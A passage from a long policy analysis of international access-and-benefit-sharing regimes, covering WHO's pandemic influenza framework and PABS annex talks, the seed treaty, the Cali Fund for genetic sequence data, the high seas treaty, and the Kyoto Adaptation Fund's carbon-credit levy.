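If all the cash had gone to the 86 countries, each would have received about $270,000 a year over the 15 years. That is somewhat less than the average African state might earn in the first years of seabed mining, but companies have already paid this money. It has supported laboratories, disease surveillance and drug regulators. Ali Elghamrawy, the chairman of the Egyptian Drug Authority, credits the programme with helping Egypt become the first African country to meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning regulator of both medicines and vaccines. Huvos (2026) acknowledges in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources.

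WHO gives the vaccine pledge as a percentage because nobody knows how much vaccine the world will be able to make when the next influenza pandemic starts. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* includes an estimate that, by 2016, manufacturers could have made 6.37 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in a year, up from 1.5 billion in 2006. The pledged 11% would be about 700 million doses. People have no immunity to H5N1 and may need two doses each. If they do, the pledge would cover about 350 million people, or 4% of the world's population, after a year of production at maximum capacity. WHO would have to pay for some of those doses.

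Hampton (2023) writes in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* that every major influenza vaccine maker has signed SMTA2. A company can promise both to donate 10% and to reserve another 10%, so an overall figure of 11% suggests that few promised both. Hampton concludes that WHO has repeatedly failed to secure enough from manufacturers and doubts that the Framework will work as its supporters expect.

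Huvos calls the Framework the "only functioning global access and benefit sharing system for public health". That description is fair for the laboratories, the contracts and the annual payments, but the companies' promises to supply vaccine remain untested. There has been no influenza pandemic since the Assembly adopted the Framework, so no company has had to hand over vaccine while governments were competing to buy it.

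### COVID-19: a pandemic without prior contracts

The coronavirus that caused COVID-19 was not an influenza virus, so companies owed WHO nothing under the Framework. In 2020 WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, created COVAX to buy vaccines for the world and divide them fairly. They hoped rich countries would also buy through COVAX, giving it enough orders to bargain with manufacturers, but most rich countries made their own deals. By March 2021, developed countries with about 16% of the world's population had ordered roughly 70% of that year's expected supply. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its whole population five times over.

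COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that. It had no prior right to any factory's output and was competing with richer buyers who had ordered earlier. Barbados, speaking for the Caribbean Community, told negotiators in July 2026 that small island states had been at the back of the queue for vaccines after viruses and genetic data had been shared promptly. It attributed this to their low purchasing power and said voluntary measures would not help them.

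### Article 12 and the missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after three years of negotiation, would extend the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Article 12 creates the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. Each would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

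The 20% share is almost twice what WHO has secured for influenza, but it is a target, as The Independent Panel (2025), a group that campaigns for stronger pandemic preparedness, points out. It also applies only to companies that sign up. A British ministerial statement, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), describes PABS as a voluntary system that life sciences companies would join for faster access to pathogens with less red tape. The terms of that access matter because a company that can get the virus without signing up has much less reason to join.

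Governments left those terms to an annex. The Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, an arrangement that *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls uncommon in international law. It then needs 60 countries to join before it takes effect, which could take years, according to *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025). Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. In November member states repeated that they intended to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

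WHO member states are still arguing about when sharing should start. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September some developed countries wanted samples of pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines or other products at that stage. Many developing countries replied that if they must share samples early, companies should share benefits early too. Some governments also resisted a proposal to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. They want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population might pose no immediate danger to people.

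### The federated and hybrid models

At talks in Geneva from 6 to 17 July 2026, negotiators considered two designs for the system. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing databases and legally binding contracts with WHO, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a Geneva Telegram from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The designs differ on who keeps the pathogens and genetic data, and on when a user becomes obliged to share benefits.

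| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical samples | A national laboratory sends them to a reference laboratory under a standard contract | Laboratories in the WHO network send them under a binding shipping agreement |
| Genetic sequences | Stay in national or regional databases, where researchers analyse them | Go to databases that WHO recognises, some of which let users remain anonymous |
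| Duty to share benefits | Users accept it before they get access | Depends on the route: before access, later, or not at all |
| Main risk | Slower research and isolated data | Companies use the data and share nothing |

A genetic sequence is the virus's genome written out as a string of letters. Under the federated model, a researcher in Berlin who wants to study a sequence from Nigeria would register once with a central WHO hub and accept the conditions. The analysis would run on a computer system linked to the Nigerian database, and the researcher would receive only the results unless Nigeria allowed a download. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, reports that a manufacturer would also have to sign a WHO contract setting aside 10% of its products as a donation and another 10% at cost. "At cost" is stricter than the "affordable prices" in Article 12.

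The European Union and others argue that centralised control could delay access to information about pathogens. In response, the African proposal cites a European genomic data project across 22 countries that, by its account, can answer queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. But besides fast answers, scientists tracking an outbreak usually want to compare sequences from many places, including some outside the system, and they may need to try methods that the hub's software does not support.

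The hybrid model builds on the observation that countries already share pathogen data in many ways. *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes three routes to a sample, which the European presentation colour-coded. On the green route, the recipient signs a shipping agreement with no duty to share benefits. On the orange route, it promises to sign a benefit-sharing contract later. On the red route, it must sign that contract before receiving the sample. The orange route has a precedent in EU law on genetic resources, but that law sets a time limit for concluding the contract and the proposal does not. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes the model, and they present green as the EU's preferred route.

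The EU's case for flexibility has support outside government. Alexandra Finch, who manages a project for the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, told an interviewer that scientists used a range of platforms during the recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Finch thinks a hybrid system best reflects this practice and could attract more benefits. But Finch also wants enforceable duties to share those benefits and permanent identifiers to trace how people use the data.

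More than 80 developing countries, with three-quarters of the world's population, want standard contracts that everyone must accept before receiving samples or sequences. They presented drafts in December 2025. The dispute has since narrowed a little. The EU had earlier suggested that countries should share dangerous pathogens without contracts, but in July it accepted that a binding agreement must govern every transfer of samples from the WHO network. Such an agreement can regulate safe handling and still leave out vaccines, however. The developing countries want the benefit-sharing terms in the contract that recipients sign to get samples.

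Suppose a company makes 500 million doses of a new vaccine that cost $4 each to produce and would sell for $10. Under a contract to donate 10% and supply another 10% at cost, it would give up $500 million in sales on the donated doses and $300 million in profit on the others. If it could use a green route or download the sequence anonymously, it would save $800 million by refusing to sign. A few companies might sign anyway for their reputation or relations with WHO, but their competitors could free-ride on them.

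### The tracing problem

Hampton argues that trading access for benefits cannot deliver fairness and that global health policy should abandon it. Hampton's practical reason is that vaccine research depends less and less on physical samples. Once a laboratory has read a virus's genome and posted the sequence online, a company elsewhere can order synthetic copies of the relevant genes and start designing a vaccine. During COVID-19, researchers started developing medical products from sequences in two public databases, GISAID and GenBank, before they could obtain physical samples.

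SMTA2 covers samples and the genetic material in them, but not genetic sequence data. A company that worked only from a sequence database could therefore make an influenza vaccine without signing the contract. Hampton accepts that this loophole matters less for influenza at present, because existing manufacturers have already signed and their commitments still apply if they switch to using sequences. It matters more for new companies, and for diseases whose vaccine makers have not signed anything.

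Extending the contracts to sequences only partly solves the problem, because WHO would still have to prove which country's data a company used. Patients in two countries who caught the same strain may carry almost identical viruses, so the finished vaccine may contain no evidence of whose data it was based on. The company may also have copies from several sources.

Samples are also a weak bargaining tool once a virus spreads. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazil's laws on genetic resources delayed access to Zika virus samples in 2016. The dispute became pointless when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect the virus themselves. A country has the most leverage while others lack the virus, and a pandemic virus by definition spreads to other countries.

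In *When science meets sovereignty*, the legal scholar Adam Strobeyko reviews 14 national laws and concludes that state control at the point of access does not suit data that crosses borders in large volumes. Strobeyko would keep standard contracts for physical samples, but users of sequence data would take on benefit-sharing duties later, when they published research, filed patents or sold products. They would have to disclose which sequences they had used, so the plan still involves some tracing.

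Love (2026) goes further in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, and would not make benefits depend on tracing at all. Love argues that countries share pathogens through too many channels for access to provide reliable leverage, and that conditions on data obstruct the collaboration that produces vaccines quickly. Under the group's proposal, a government would authorise a pandemic vaccine only if the manufacturer had a binding contract with WHO to share it, regardless of where the virus came from.

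This is a better trigger, because companies can hide where they got a sequence but cannot secretly sell a vaccine to millions of people. But it puts the burden on different governments. If Ghana's regulator refused to approve a vaccine until the company signed, the company could sell its limited supply elsewhere and leave Ghana without the vaccine. If the United States and the European Union imposed the same rule, few large manufacturers could afford to refuse. Love's proposal therefore depends on rich countries using their markets to impose a duty on their own companies for the benefit of other countries. If a company refused during an emergency, those rich countries would also have to withhold its vaccine from their own citizens. Asking companies to sign before an emergency would make the threat to withhold approval easier to believe.

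### The case for keeping the link

Developing countries that defend the link have legal and tactical reasons. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network argues that Article 12 already settles the matter because it puts access and benefits on an "equal footing". On this view, guaranteeing access while leaving benefits to a later promise would rewrite a bargain that governments made in 2025. An article in Third World Resurgence, the network's magazine, points out that outside the annex the Agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including on technology transfer. If developing countries agreed to share pathogens unconditionally, they would also have little left to offer in return for binding duties on manufacturers.

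One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that as long as developed countries object to contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". The threat is credible because Indonesia has already refused to share samples. Another refusal could do real damage to disease surveillance, as Indonesia's did.

Defenders also think Love exaggerates the difficulty of tracing. In their plans, users would register and accept conditions, and each sequence would carry a permanent identifier. GISAID already requires registration, and Germany has described it at WHO as an open-access database. Managers of Pathoplexus, a newer database, reportedly told negotiators that registration does not necessarily conflict with their values. These are good answers to the claim that registration would end open science, but they do not address a scientist who posts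 the same sequence on GenBank, which has no registration, or a country that stays outside the system.

Some legal scholars also object in principle to exchanging samples for vaccines, arguing that a country's claim to vaccines should depend on need and not on whether it has a virus to trade. The influenza Framework partly meets this objection because companies give their vaccine to WHO, which can allocate it by need, including to countries that supplied no samples.

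The influenza experience also suggests an answer to the Zika problem. Indonesia's leverage was temporary, but companies that signed SMTA2 took on lasting obligations, and they signed before a pandemic, when the cost to them was still hypothetical. PABS could work similarly if manufacturers joined early to get quick, routine access to many pathogens. It would work badly if WHO had to find them and negotiate after a pandemic had started, when they could already get the virus from a local hospital.

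The pharmaceutical industry has offered its own commitments. In *Sixth resumed meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG 6)* (2026), IFPMA, the international manufacturers' federation, pointed negotiators to a declaration and a statement it had written on fair access. Caribbean governments have said such voluntary pledges would not help them.

### American deals outside WHO

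The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine developers, formally left WHO in January 2026. Since SMTA2 is a contract between WHO and a company, the withdrawal does not by itself end an American company's influenza commitments. PABS is more vulnerable to the withdrawal because the United States takes no part in the system's rules, has no obligation to make its companies join, and is arranging its own supply of samples.

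In November 2025 the American government began negotiating health agreements with several African countries. MSF (Doctors Without Borders, 2026) reports that these agreements would oblige countries to share pathogens and data promptly for 25 years, in exchange for five years of declining American health aid. According to MSF, they include no firm commitment to supply vaccines, tests or treatments. Few official documents are public, and the exact terms may vary between countries. MSF warns that the deals could create an opaque process parallel to the PABS talks.

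A country that signed such a deal in 2026 would still have to provide samples in 2050, about 20 years after the promised aid had ended. If a dangerous virus appeared there in 2040, American agencies could obtain it directly and give it to an American company, which would not need PABS and might owe nothing to WHO or the country of origin. A health ministry might still reasonably accept, because five years of money for clinics and medicines has a definite value, while PABS offers a share of vaccines that do not yet exist, under an annex that governments have not finished.

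A country with a bilateral deal may still be able to send the same samples to WHO, so surveillance could continue. But the deals weaken developing countries' bargaining position, which depends on companies having no easier way to get the virus. The Africa Group's proposal describes federated access as "the only route" to its members' data, but any member that has promised the same data to the United States has already agreed to another route.

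## Seeds and genetic data: payments by users

Only a few companies make influenza vaccine, and WHO has a contract with each major one. By contrast, thousands of plant breeders, drug companies and laboratories use seeds and genetic data, and outsiders can rarely tell what went into a finished product. Governments have set up common pools for these resources, but the pools rely on users to declare what they owe, and very few users have done so.

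Under the older approach, each country negotiates its own deals with users. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which Indonesia invoked in the bird flu dispute, requires a German company that wants to study a Peruvian plant to get Peru's consent and agree on terms, such as a fee or a share of later sales. The Convention's Nagoya Protocol of 2010 also requires the user's country, here Germany, to check that companies there obtained their material legally. Negotiating each deal separately is expensive for both sides. Strobeyko notes that a company can also look for similar material in a country that imposes fewer conditions. If the same plant grows in Ecuador and Ecuador asks for less, Peru may get nothing.

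### The seed pool

Separate deals suit crops especially badly, because a modern wheat variety may descend from dozens of older ones collected in many countries, and no breeder could negotiate with all those countries. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004, puts major food crops into a shared pool instead. It has 155 members, including the United States. The pool covers 35 crop genera (groups of closely related species) and 29 forage species, according to *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025), a record of the members' meeting in Lima in November 2025. It includes wheat, rice, maize and potatoes but not soybeans, groundnuts or tomatoes.

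Anyone who wants a sample, usually from a public seed bank, signs the same standard contract, which members agreed in 2006. A breeder must pay only if it sells a new variety containing material from the pool and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding. A patent can have that effect, as can a licence that forbids breeding. Ordinary plant breeders' rights generally leave competitors free to breed from the variety, so a company that relies on them is encouraged but not required to pay.

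The seller of a variety that is closed to other breeders must pay 0.77% of sales, or $77,000 a year on annual sales of $10 million. The seller owes nothing if the variety is left open to other breeders.

A company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of all varieties of that crop, including those that are not closed or contain nothing from the pool. If the $10 million variety is the only seed of that crop it sells, it pays $50,000. If it sells $100 million of that crop's seed, it pays $500,000. In this example, the formula is cheaper only when the company's total sales of the crop's seed are below $15.4 million, so it has little appeal for large firms.

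Both formulas depend on honest reporting by the company. After years of crossing, a rival or a seed bank cannot easily tell whether a new variety contains pool material. In Lima, Morocco proposed that the treaty's secretariat collect information about the contracts from seed providers and share it confidentially with the members. Canada opposed the idea and delegates dropped it.

Spain told the same meeting, on behalf of the European members, that compulsory payments by users make up only 2% of contributions to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund. The other 98% is voluntary and comes mostly from governments. In its latest round of grants, the fund approved 28 projects worth $11 million. If that money came in the same proportions, users' compulsory payments supplied about $220,000 of it. The contract would charge that much on less than $29 million of closed seed sales, while the world seed market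 is worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

Part of the shortfall is due to delay, because a new variety can take ten years or more to breed, but that explanation is much weaker now than it was in 2012. Companies have not made up the difference voluntarily either. A draft resolution in Lima noted that the private sector had made no voluntary contributions in 2024 or 2025, but delegates deleted that paragraph at the United States' suggestion.

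### The Cali Fund

Companies that work from digital sequences can avoid both the Nagoya rules and the seed contract, just as vaccine makers can avoid WHO's contract for virus samples. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity responded by creating the Cali Fund, which pools payments from users of sequence data. They agreed its rules at their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, and launched it in Rome in February 2025. UNDP's *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026) describes it as the first fund of its kind to rely mainly on private companies.

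The suggested contribution is 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. It applies to companies in sectors likely to use sequence data that meet at least two of three size thresholds, which Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* gives as follows:

- $20 million in total assets
- $50 million in turnover
- $5 million in profit, averaged over three years

Contributions are voluntary. By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, although its founders had hoped to raise billions, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026) reports that the money came from three companies. A company that just met the turnover and profit thresholds would contribute $50,000 under either formula, about seven times the fund's total.

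Government money has been much easier to raise. CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that new funding for biodiversity at the Convention's next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, included $560 million through the Global Environment Facility, which donor governments finance.

Delegates in Yerevan had to decide whether to run the Cali Fund with imperfect rules or refine the rules first. The conference president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, does some of each. It keeps the suggested rates, does not make payment compulsory, and sets up a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. In the meantime, companies that contribute could receive annual certificates. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries signed off on all the major texts, so the final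 decision probably resembles this draft.

It also lets the fund pay out before 2028, but only once it holds $150 million. Raising that sum in one year at 0.1% of revenue would require full payment from companies with combined annual revenue of $150 billion. Half the money would go to governments of developing countries and of countries in transition to market economies, and half to indigenous peoples and local communities. Of the governments' half, 70% would be allocated by a measure of each country's biodiversity, 10% by income, and 20% equally among all countries. Unlike under the formulas for seabed royalties, a large population would not in itself increase a country's share.

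### Whether AI developers owe anything

Some AI models train directly on DNA or protein sequences and can then propose new proteins. The fund's rules cover this work, since the sectors listed in the 2024 decision include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, breeding and biotechnology, as well as information services related to sequence data, including artificial intelligence.

The fund's first contributor was TierraViva AI, a British AI start-up that gave $1,000, as Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports. The other two contributors gave $6,085 between them, so no large AI developer can have paid close to the suggested rate.

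How much a frontier lab would owe is unclear, since a general-purpose model may have learned some biology from ordinary text and may also have trained on sequence databases. The Yerevan draft includes a request for views from governments and others on what "direct and indirect use" means. The amount depends even more on which revenue is counted. In *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources*, a letter sent during the talks, the COP17 president asked ministers whether companies should pay on total revenue or be allowed to count only products that use sequence data. Suppose a technology company earns $300 billion a year, including $10 million from a protein-design model. At 0.1%, it would owe $300 million on its total revenue but $10,000 if only the protein-design model counted. The Yerevan draft leaves this question to the working group.

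Another gap is that an AI firm that makes a loss owes nothing, however heavily it uses the data, if companies may choose the profit formula.

### Why companies stay out

The simplest explanation is that paying is optional and competitors don't pay. A drug company with $40 billion in revenue would pay $40 million a year under the revenue formula, and few finance directors would volunteer that. But the firms also have complaints that a government could address.

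Companies face legal uncertainty because the Yerevan draft leaves national laws on genetic resources in force. A company could pay the Cali Fund and then face a separate demand from the country where a sequence originated. Strobeyko calls this build-up of obligations "stacking" and recommends certificates that all the different regimes would recognise. The Cali certificates could serve this purpose, but only if national governments give them legal effect. The draft only asks governments what that would require. The Straits Times also reports that few countries have created incentives to contribute and that, according to experts, companies want stronger rules and safeguards.

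Users also have free alternatives. A plant breeder can work with its own collection, or cross a competitor's variety where breeders' rights allow it. The seed pool still offers breeders who sign its contract samples they may be unable to get elsewhere. The Cali Fund has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay, because their researchers can download sequences from public databases anyway.

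### Subscriptions and the failure in Lima

Some governments want to replace payments on individual varieties with a subscription. A seed company would pay a small percentage of all its seed sales every year and could use anything in the pool. Nobody would need to trace which varieties contained material from the pool. The fund would start to receive money without waiting for a variety to reach the market, and a company that had already paid would have no reason to avoid using the pool.

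Members have argued about whether the subscription should be the only way to get access. In Lima, most developing countries wanted a subscription-only system, while many developed countries wanted to keep a single-access option, under which a company pays only in connection with the material it takes.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of seed a year. It takes one sample from the pool, spends ten years breeding a closed variety, and then sells $10 million of that variety a year for another ten. Under single access, at today's rate of 0.77%, it would pay $770,000 over the 20 years, all in the second decade. A subscription at an illustrative 0.1% of all its seed sales would cost $2 million. The company would subscribe only if it expected to sell more than about $26 million a year of closed varieties containing pool material in the second decade. When both options exist, light users will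 choose single access and the fund will lose their subscriptions.

One argument for single access is that a small breeder who needs one sample should not have to pay on everything it sells. Another is that a subscription-only pool might drive companies out, since many have other sources of seed. The second argument is serious while membership is voluntary. It would be much weaker if governments charged every seed company, including those that never use the pool, but that would be a tax, and the reform under negotiation in Lima left companies free to stay out.

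The members had been trying to raise user payments since 2013, through 14 meetings of a working group. They disagreed about the payment structure and about what the contract and the pool should cover. Many developed countries opposed including sequence data in the contract because the term has no agreed definition. Most developing countries were reluctant to open the pool to all crops, citing sovereignty over their own seeds.

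On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, offered a compromise. Members would adopt the revised contract at once and settle the rates, the thresholds and the longer crop list at their next session. Subscription payments might also count as payment for sequence data. Switzerland, the United States and several European countries supported the proposal, but developing countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Near East refused it. They objected to the payment structure, the confidentiality clauses, and receiving a complex legal text in English only, after days of closed meetings. In *Seed Treaty*, written for Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) say the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. Adopting the contract before the rates were settled would have been risky for the countries that expect to receive the money.

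The meeting ended without agreement, so the 2006 contract and its 0.77% payment rate remain in force. The United States said it had no mandate to continue the process unless members adopted the new contract. Seed World, a trade magazine, reported an uncomfortable sense that international cooperation on seeds "may be approaching its breaking point".

### The high seas treaty

The 2023 agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the high seas treaty, covers the genes of organisms from international waters, including sequence data. It provides a way to collect money without requiring anyone to declare that they have used these genes or data. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026.

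Under Article 14, developed countries that join must pay into a special fund every year. Each owes an amount equal to half its assessed contribution to the treaty's own budget, so a country assessed at $200,000 pays another $100,000. The payment is due even if no company in that country has ever worked with a marine gene, so officials don't have to trace genetic sequences and companies gain nothing by hiding them.

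The sums will be small because they depend on administrative costs rather than company earnings. If the treaty's budget were $15 million a year, about the same as the Seabed Authority's, and developed members covered 80% of it, the special fund would receive $6 million. Taxpayers would provide that money, and a company that made a billion-dollar drug from a deep-sea microbe would owe nothing unless its government chose to charge it.

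The members can replace this arrangement later, by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. Their options include a percentage of product sales, which would bring back the tracing problem, and a fee based on each country's overall level of activity, which would mostly avoid it. A member may delay applying the new terms for up to four years. Members must hold their first conference by mid-January 2027, and the size of the first payments depends on the budget they adopt.

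## The Kyoto Adaptation Fund: a levy on carbon credits

The Cali Fund depends on companies to report and pay what they owe. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty adopted in 1997, placed its levy on carbon credits, which existed only in a UN registry. Whenever UN officials issued credits to a project in a developing country, the registry moved 2% of them to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against the effects of climate change, such as floods and drought. The sale of those credits has raised more than $220 million, about 30,000 times what the Cali Fund has collected. Most of that money came in before the price of credits collapsed in 2011 and 2012, and the Adaptation Fund has since relied mainly on donations.

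### From credit to project

The Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let the first group meet part of their limits by paying for cuts in the second. Suppose a German company must cut 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost it €40 a tonne at home. If it buys credits for €15 each from a project in Brazil that captures gas from a landfill, it saves €1.25 million, Brazil gets the investment, and global emissions should fall by the same amount. (Critics doubted the last part, because some projects would have gone ahead without the credits.)

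The Fund's share passed through five steps:

1. A developer registered a project with the CDM's Executive Board, with an estimate of what emissions would have been without it.
2. An independent auditor checked the results, and the Board issued one credit for each tonne avoided.
3. The registry put 2% of the credits in an account for the Adaptation Fund and the rest in the accounts of the developer and its partners. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt.
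4. The World Bank, as the Fund's trustee, sold the Fund's credits on the market.
5. The Fund's board chose adaptation projects and paid the institutions that ran them.

A project that earned 100,000 credits gave the Fund 2,000. At €20 each, those were worth €40,000. At 40 cents they were worth €800.

The developer never had to send a payment, so it had nothing to withhold or under-report. A developer that refused the levy could not get the credits. Few other regimes have been so cheap to enforce, and this one worked because one body controlled the registry where every credit was first issued.

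The levy also affected who controlled the money. According to the Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*, the Fund's founders originally intended the levy to be its only source of income. Since the money came from projects in developing countries rather than donors' budgets, those countries had a strong claim to run the Fund, and they got a majority on its 16-member board. Under the Kyoto rules, if the board could not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the members present, so developing countries could block a decision but would usually need a few other members to pass one.

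The Fund also pioneered "direct access". International climate money usually reaches a country through a UN agency or a development bank, which designs the project and charges a fee. The Adaptation Fund lets a national institution take on this role once a panel has checked its ability to manage money and projects. UNFCCC's *Report of the Adaptation Fund Board* (2025), written for the governments that oversee the Fund, counts 37 accredited national institutions in June 2025, alongside 9 regional and 15 multilateral ones. The national institutions include Kenya's National Environment Trust Fund and an agricultural bank in Senegal.

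By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved about $1.45 billion for 361 projects, or about $4 million each, according to Climate Funds Update's *Climate Finance Fundamentals 3* (2026). The much larger Green Climate Fund had approved $5.5 billion for adaptation. In its latest fundraising strategy, the Adaptation Fund (2026) claims more than 65 million beneficiaries for $1.39 billion, or roughly $21 a person. That count probably includes both people who gained a great deal, such as farmers with new irrigation, and people who just live in an area with a new flood warning system.

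### Why the price collapsed

Prices for CDM credits peaked in 2008 and fell sharply from the middle of 2011. The prices below are approximate.

| Time | Price per credit | Value of the Fund's 2,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2008 | €20 | €40,000 |
| Spring 2011 | €12 | €24,000 |
| Early 2012 | €4 | €8,000 |
| 2013 | €0.40 | €800 |

Companies bought credits only because governments required them to cut emissions, and those requirements turned out to be weaker than project developers had expected.

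Industrialised countries had promised a modest cut in their combined emissions, about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Russia and Ukraine were already far below their limits because much of their industry had closed after the Soviet Union broke up, so they had spare allowances to sell. The recession that began in 2008 then reduced emissions in Europe. When a second round of targets began in 2013, Japan and Russia took none, and Canada had left the Protocol.

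The United States should have been the largest buyer, since it produced more than a third of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. It signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

That left the European Union, whose emissions trading system required power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emitted. Companies could use CDM credits in place of some permits, up to a limit of roughly 1.6 billion credits for the years to 2020. From 2013 the EU also refused credits from new projects outside the least developed countries, and from projects that destroyed certain industrial gases. Projects already running could still produce credits at little extra cost, so supply kept growing after demand had stopped. The CDM has issued more than two billion credits.

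In *The economics of the CDM levy*, Fankhauser and Martin (2010) expected the 2% levy to raise around $500 million by 2012. Other early estimates ran above a billion dollars. By the end of 2025, the Fund had received less than half of the $500 million from the levy.

The shortfall came from low credit prices and had almost nothing to do with evasion. The registry collected the Fund's credits as planned, but by 2013 they were nearly worthless. Two per cent of two billion credits is 40 million, which would have brought in €800 million at €20 each. The Fund's actual income averaged around $5 a credit. The €800 million is an overestimate, because buyers would have wanted fewer credits at €20.

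A fixed charge would not have helped. If governments had set the levy at 40 cents a credit, which is 2% of €20, the charge would have equalled the full price of a credit by 2013, and developers would have stopped asking for credits to be issued. A fund could protect itself somewhat by selling quickly or by saving in good years, but no collection method can raise much when there are no buyers for the credits.

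The Seabed Authority's members lost their fixed royalty rates through a renegotiation that produced a new, public treaty text. The Adaptation Fund lost revenue without any amendment to its 2% levy. Officials in Brussels limited imports of carbon credits as part of European climate policy, and the loss to adaptation projects in countries such as Senegal and Honduras was a side effect.

### Who bore the cost

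Critics could fairly call the levy a tax on poor countries, because it took credits from projects in developing countries to pay for adaptation in other developing countries. Rich countries had caused most of the warming, but when the levy began they paid no comparable charge on the emission allowances they traded with one another.

One reply is that the projects were rarely in the poorest places. China received more than half of all the credits issued, and the least developed countries were exempt from the levy. Another is that whoever pays a tax doesn't necessarily bear its cost, because prices can change in response.

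Suppose a developer expects to sell 100,000 credits at €10 each and earn €1 million. The levy leaves it with 98,000.

- If the price stays at €10, the developer earns €980,000 and bears the whole €20,000.
- If the price rises to €10.20, the developer still earns €1 million, and the buyers bear the whole cost.
- If the price rises to about €10.07, the developer loses about €13,300 and the buyers pay about €6,700 more.

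The third case matches Fankhauser and Martin's finding that sellers bear two-thirds of the levy in a market without import limits. With limits, they found that sellers can pass on almost all of it to buyers.

The limits matter because they leave buyers wanting more credits than they are allowed to use. A German company that faces a cost of €40 a tonne at home will fill its quota whether a credit costs €10 or €10.20. Sellers compete for that quota, so the price settles near their costs, and they can add the levy to it. Buyers still import the same number of credits. Fankhauser and Martin found that the levy therefore prevented almost no worthwhile trades under the limits, whereas without limits the loss rose sharply with the tax rate.

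This is a good answer to the objection for the years when the market was healthy, though it comes from an economic model rather than observed prices. It also depends on the quotas, which reduce the number of credits sold and therefore the Fund's income. Once issued credits exceeded the quotas, the argument reversed, because developers who had already built their projects competed for the few remaining buyers and could not raise prices to cover a levy, though by then 2% of a credit was worth less than a cent.

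Governments later agreed to extend the 2% levy to two markets where industrialised countries traded with one another, from the second round of targets, which began in 2013. This addressed the complaint about fairness, but by then those markets had dried up. A 2018 decision, quoted in a presentation by the Adaptation Fund (2025), preserves the Fund's right to a share from all three Kyoto markets, "if available".

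### Living on donations

The Fund began setting fundraising targets in 2012. Voluntary contributions had reached about $1.9 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $220 million from the levy. Sales of old credits still brought in $4.4 million in 2025, more than Belgium pledged in 2026.

The table compares annual targets with pledges, in millions of dollars. The figures to 2025 come from the Fund's strategy, and the 2026 figure comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*.

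| Year | Target | Pledged | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 (for 2012 and 2013) | 104 | 104% |
| 2014 | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| 2015 | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| 2016 | 80 | 81 | 101% |
| 2017 | 80 | 93 | 116% |
| 2018 | 100 | 129 | 129% |
| 2019 | 100 | 89 | 89% |
| 2020 | 100 | 116 | 116% |
| 2021 | 120 | 353 | 294% |
| 2022 | 120 | 241 | 201% |
| 2023 | 300 | 188 | 63% |
| 2024 | 300 | 133 | 44% |
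| 2025 | 300 | 138 | 46% |
| 2026 | 300 | 50 | 17% |

The fund's recent failures are partly due to its target, which the board raised to $300 million after two exceptional years. The 2024 and 2025 results would have beaten every target before 2023, but the 2026 result, the lowest in the table, would have missed them all.

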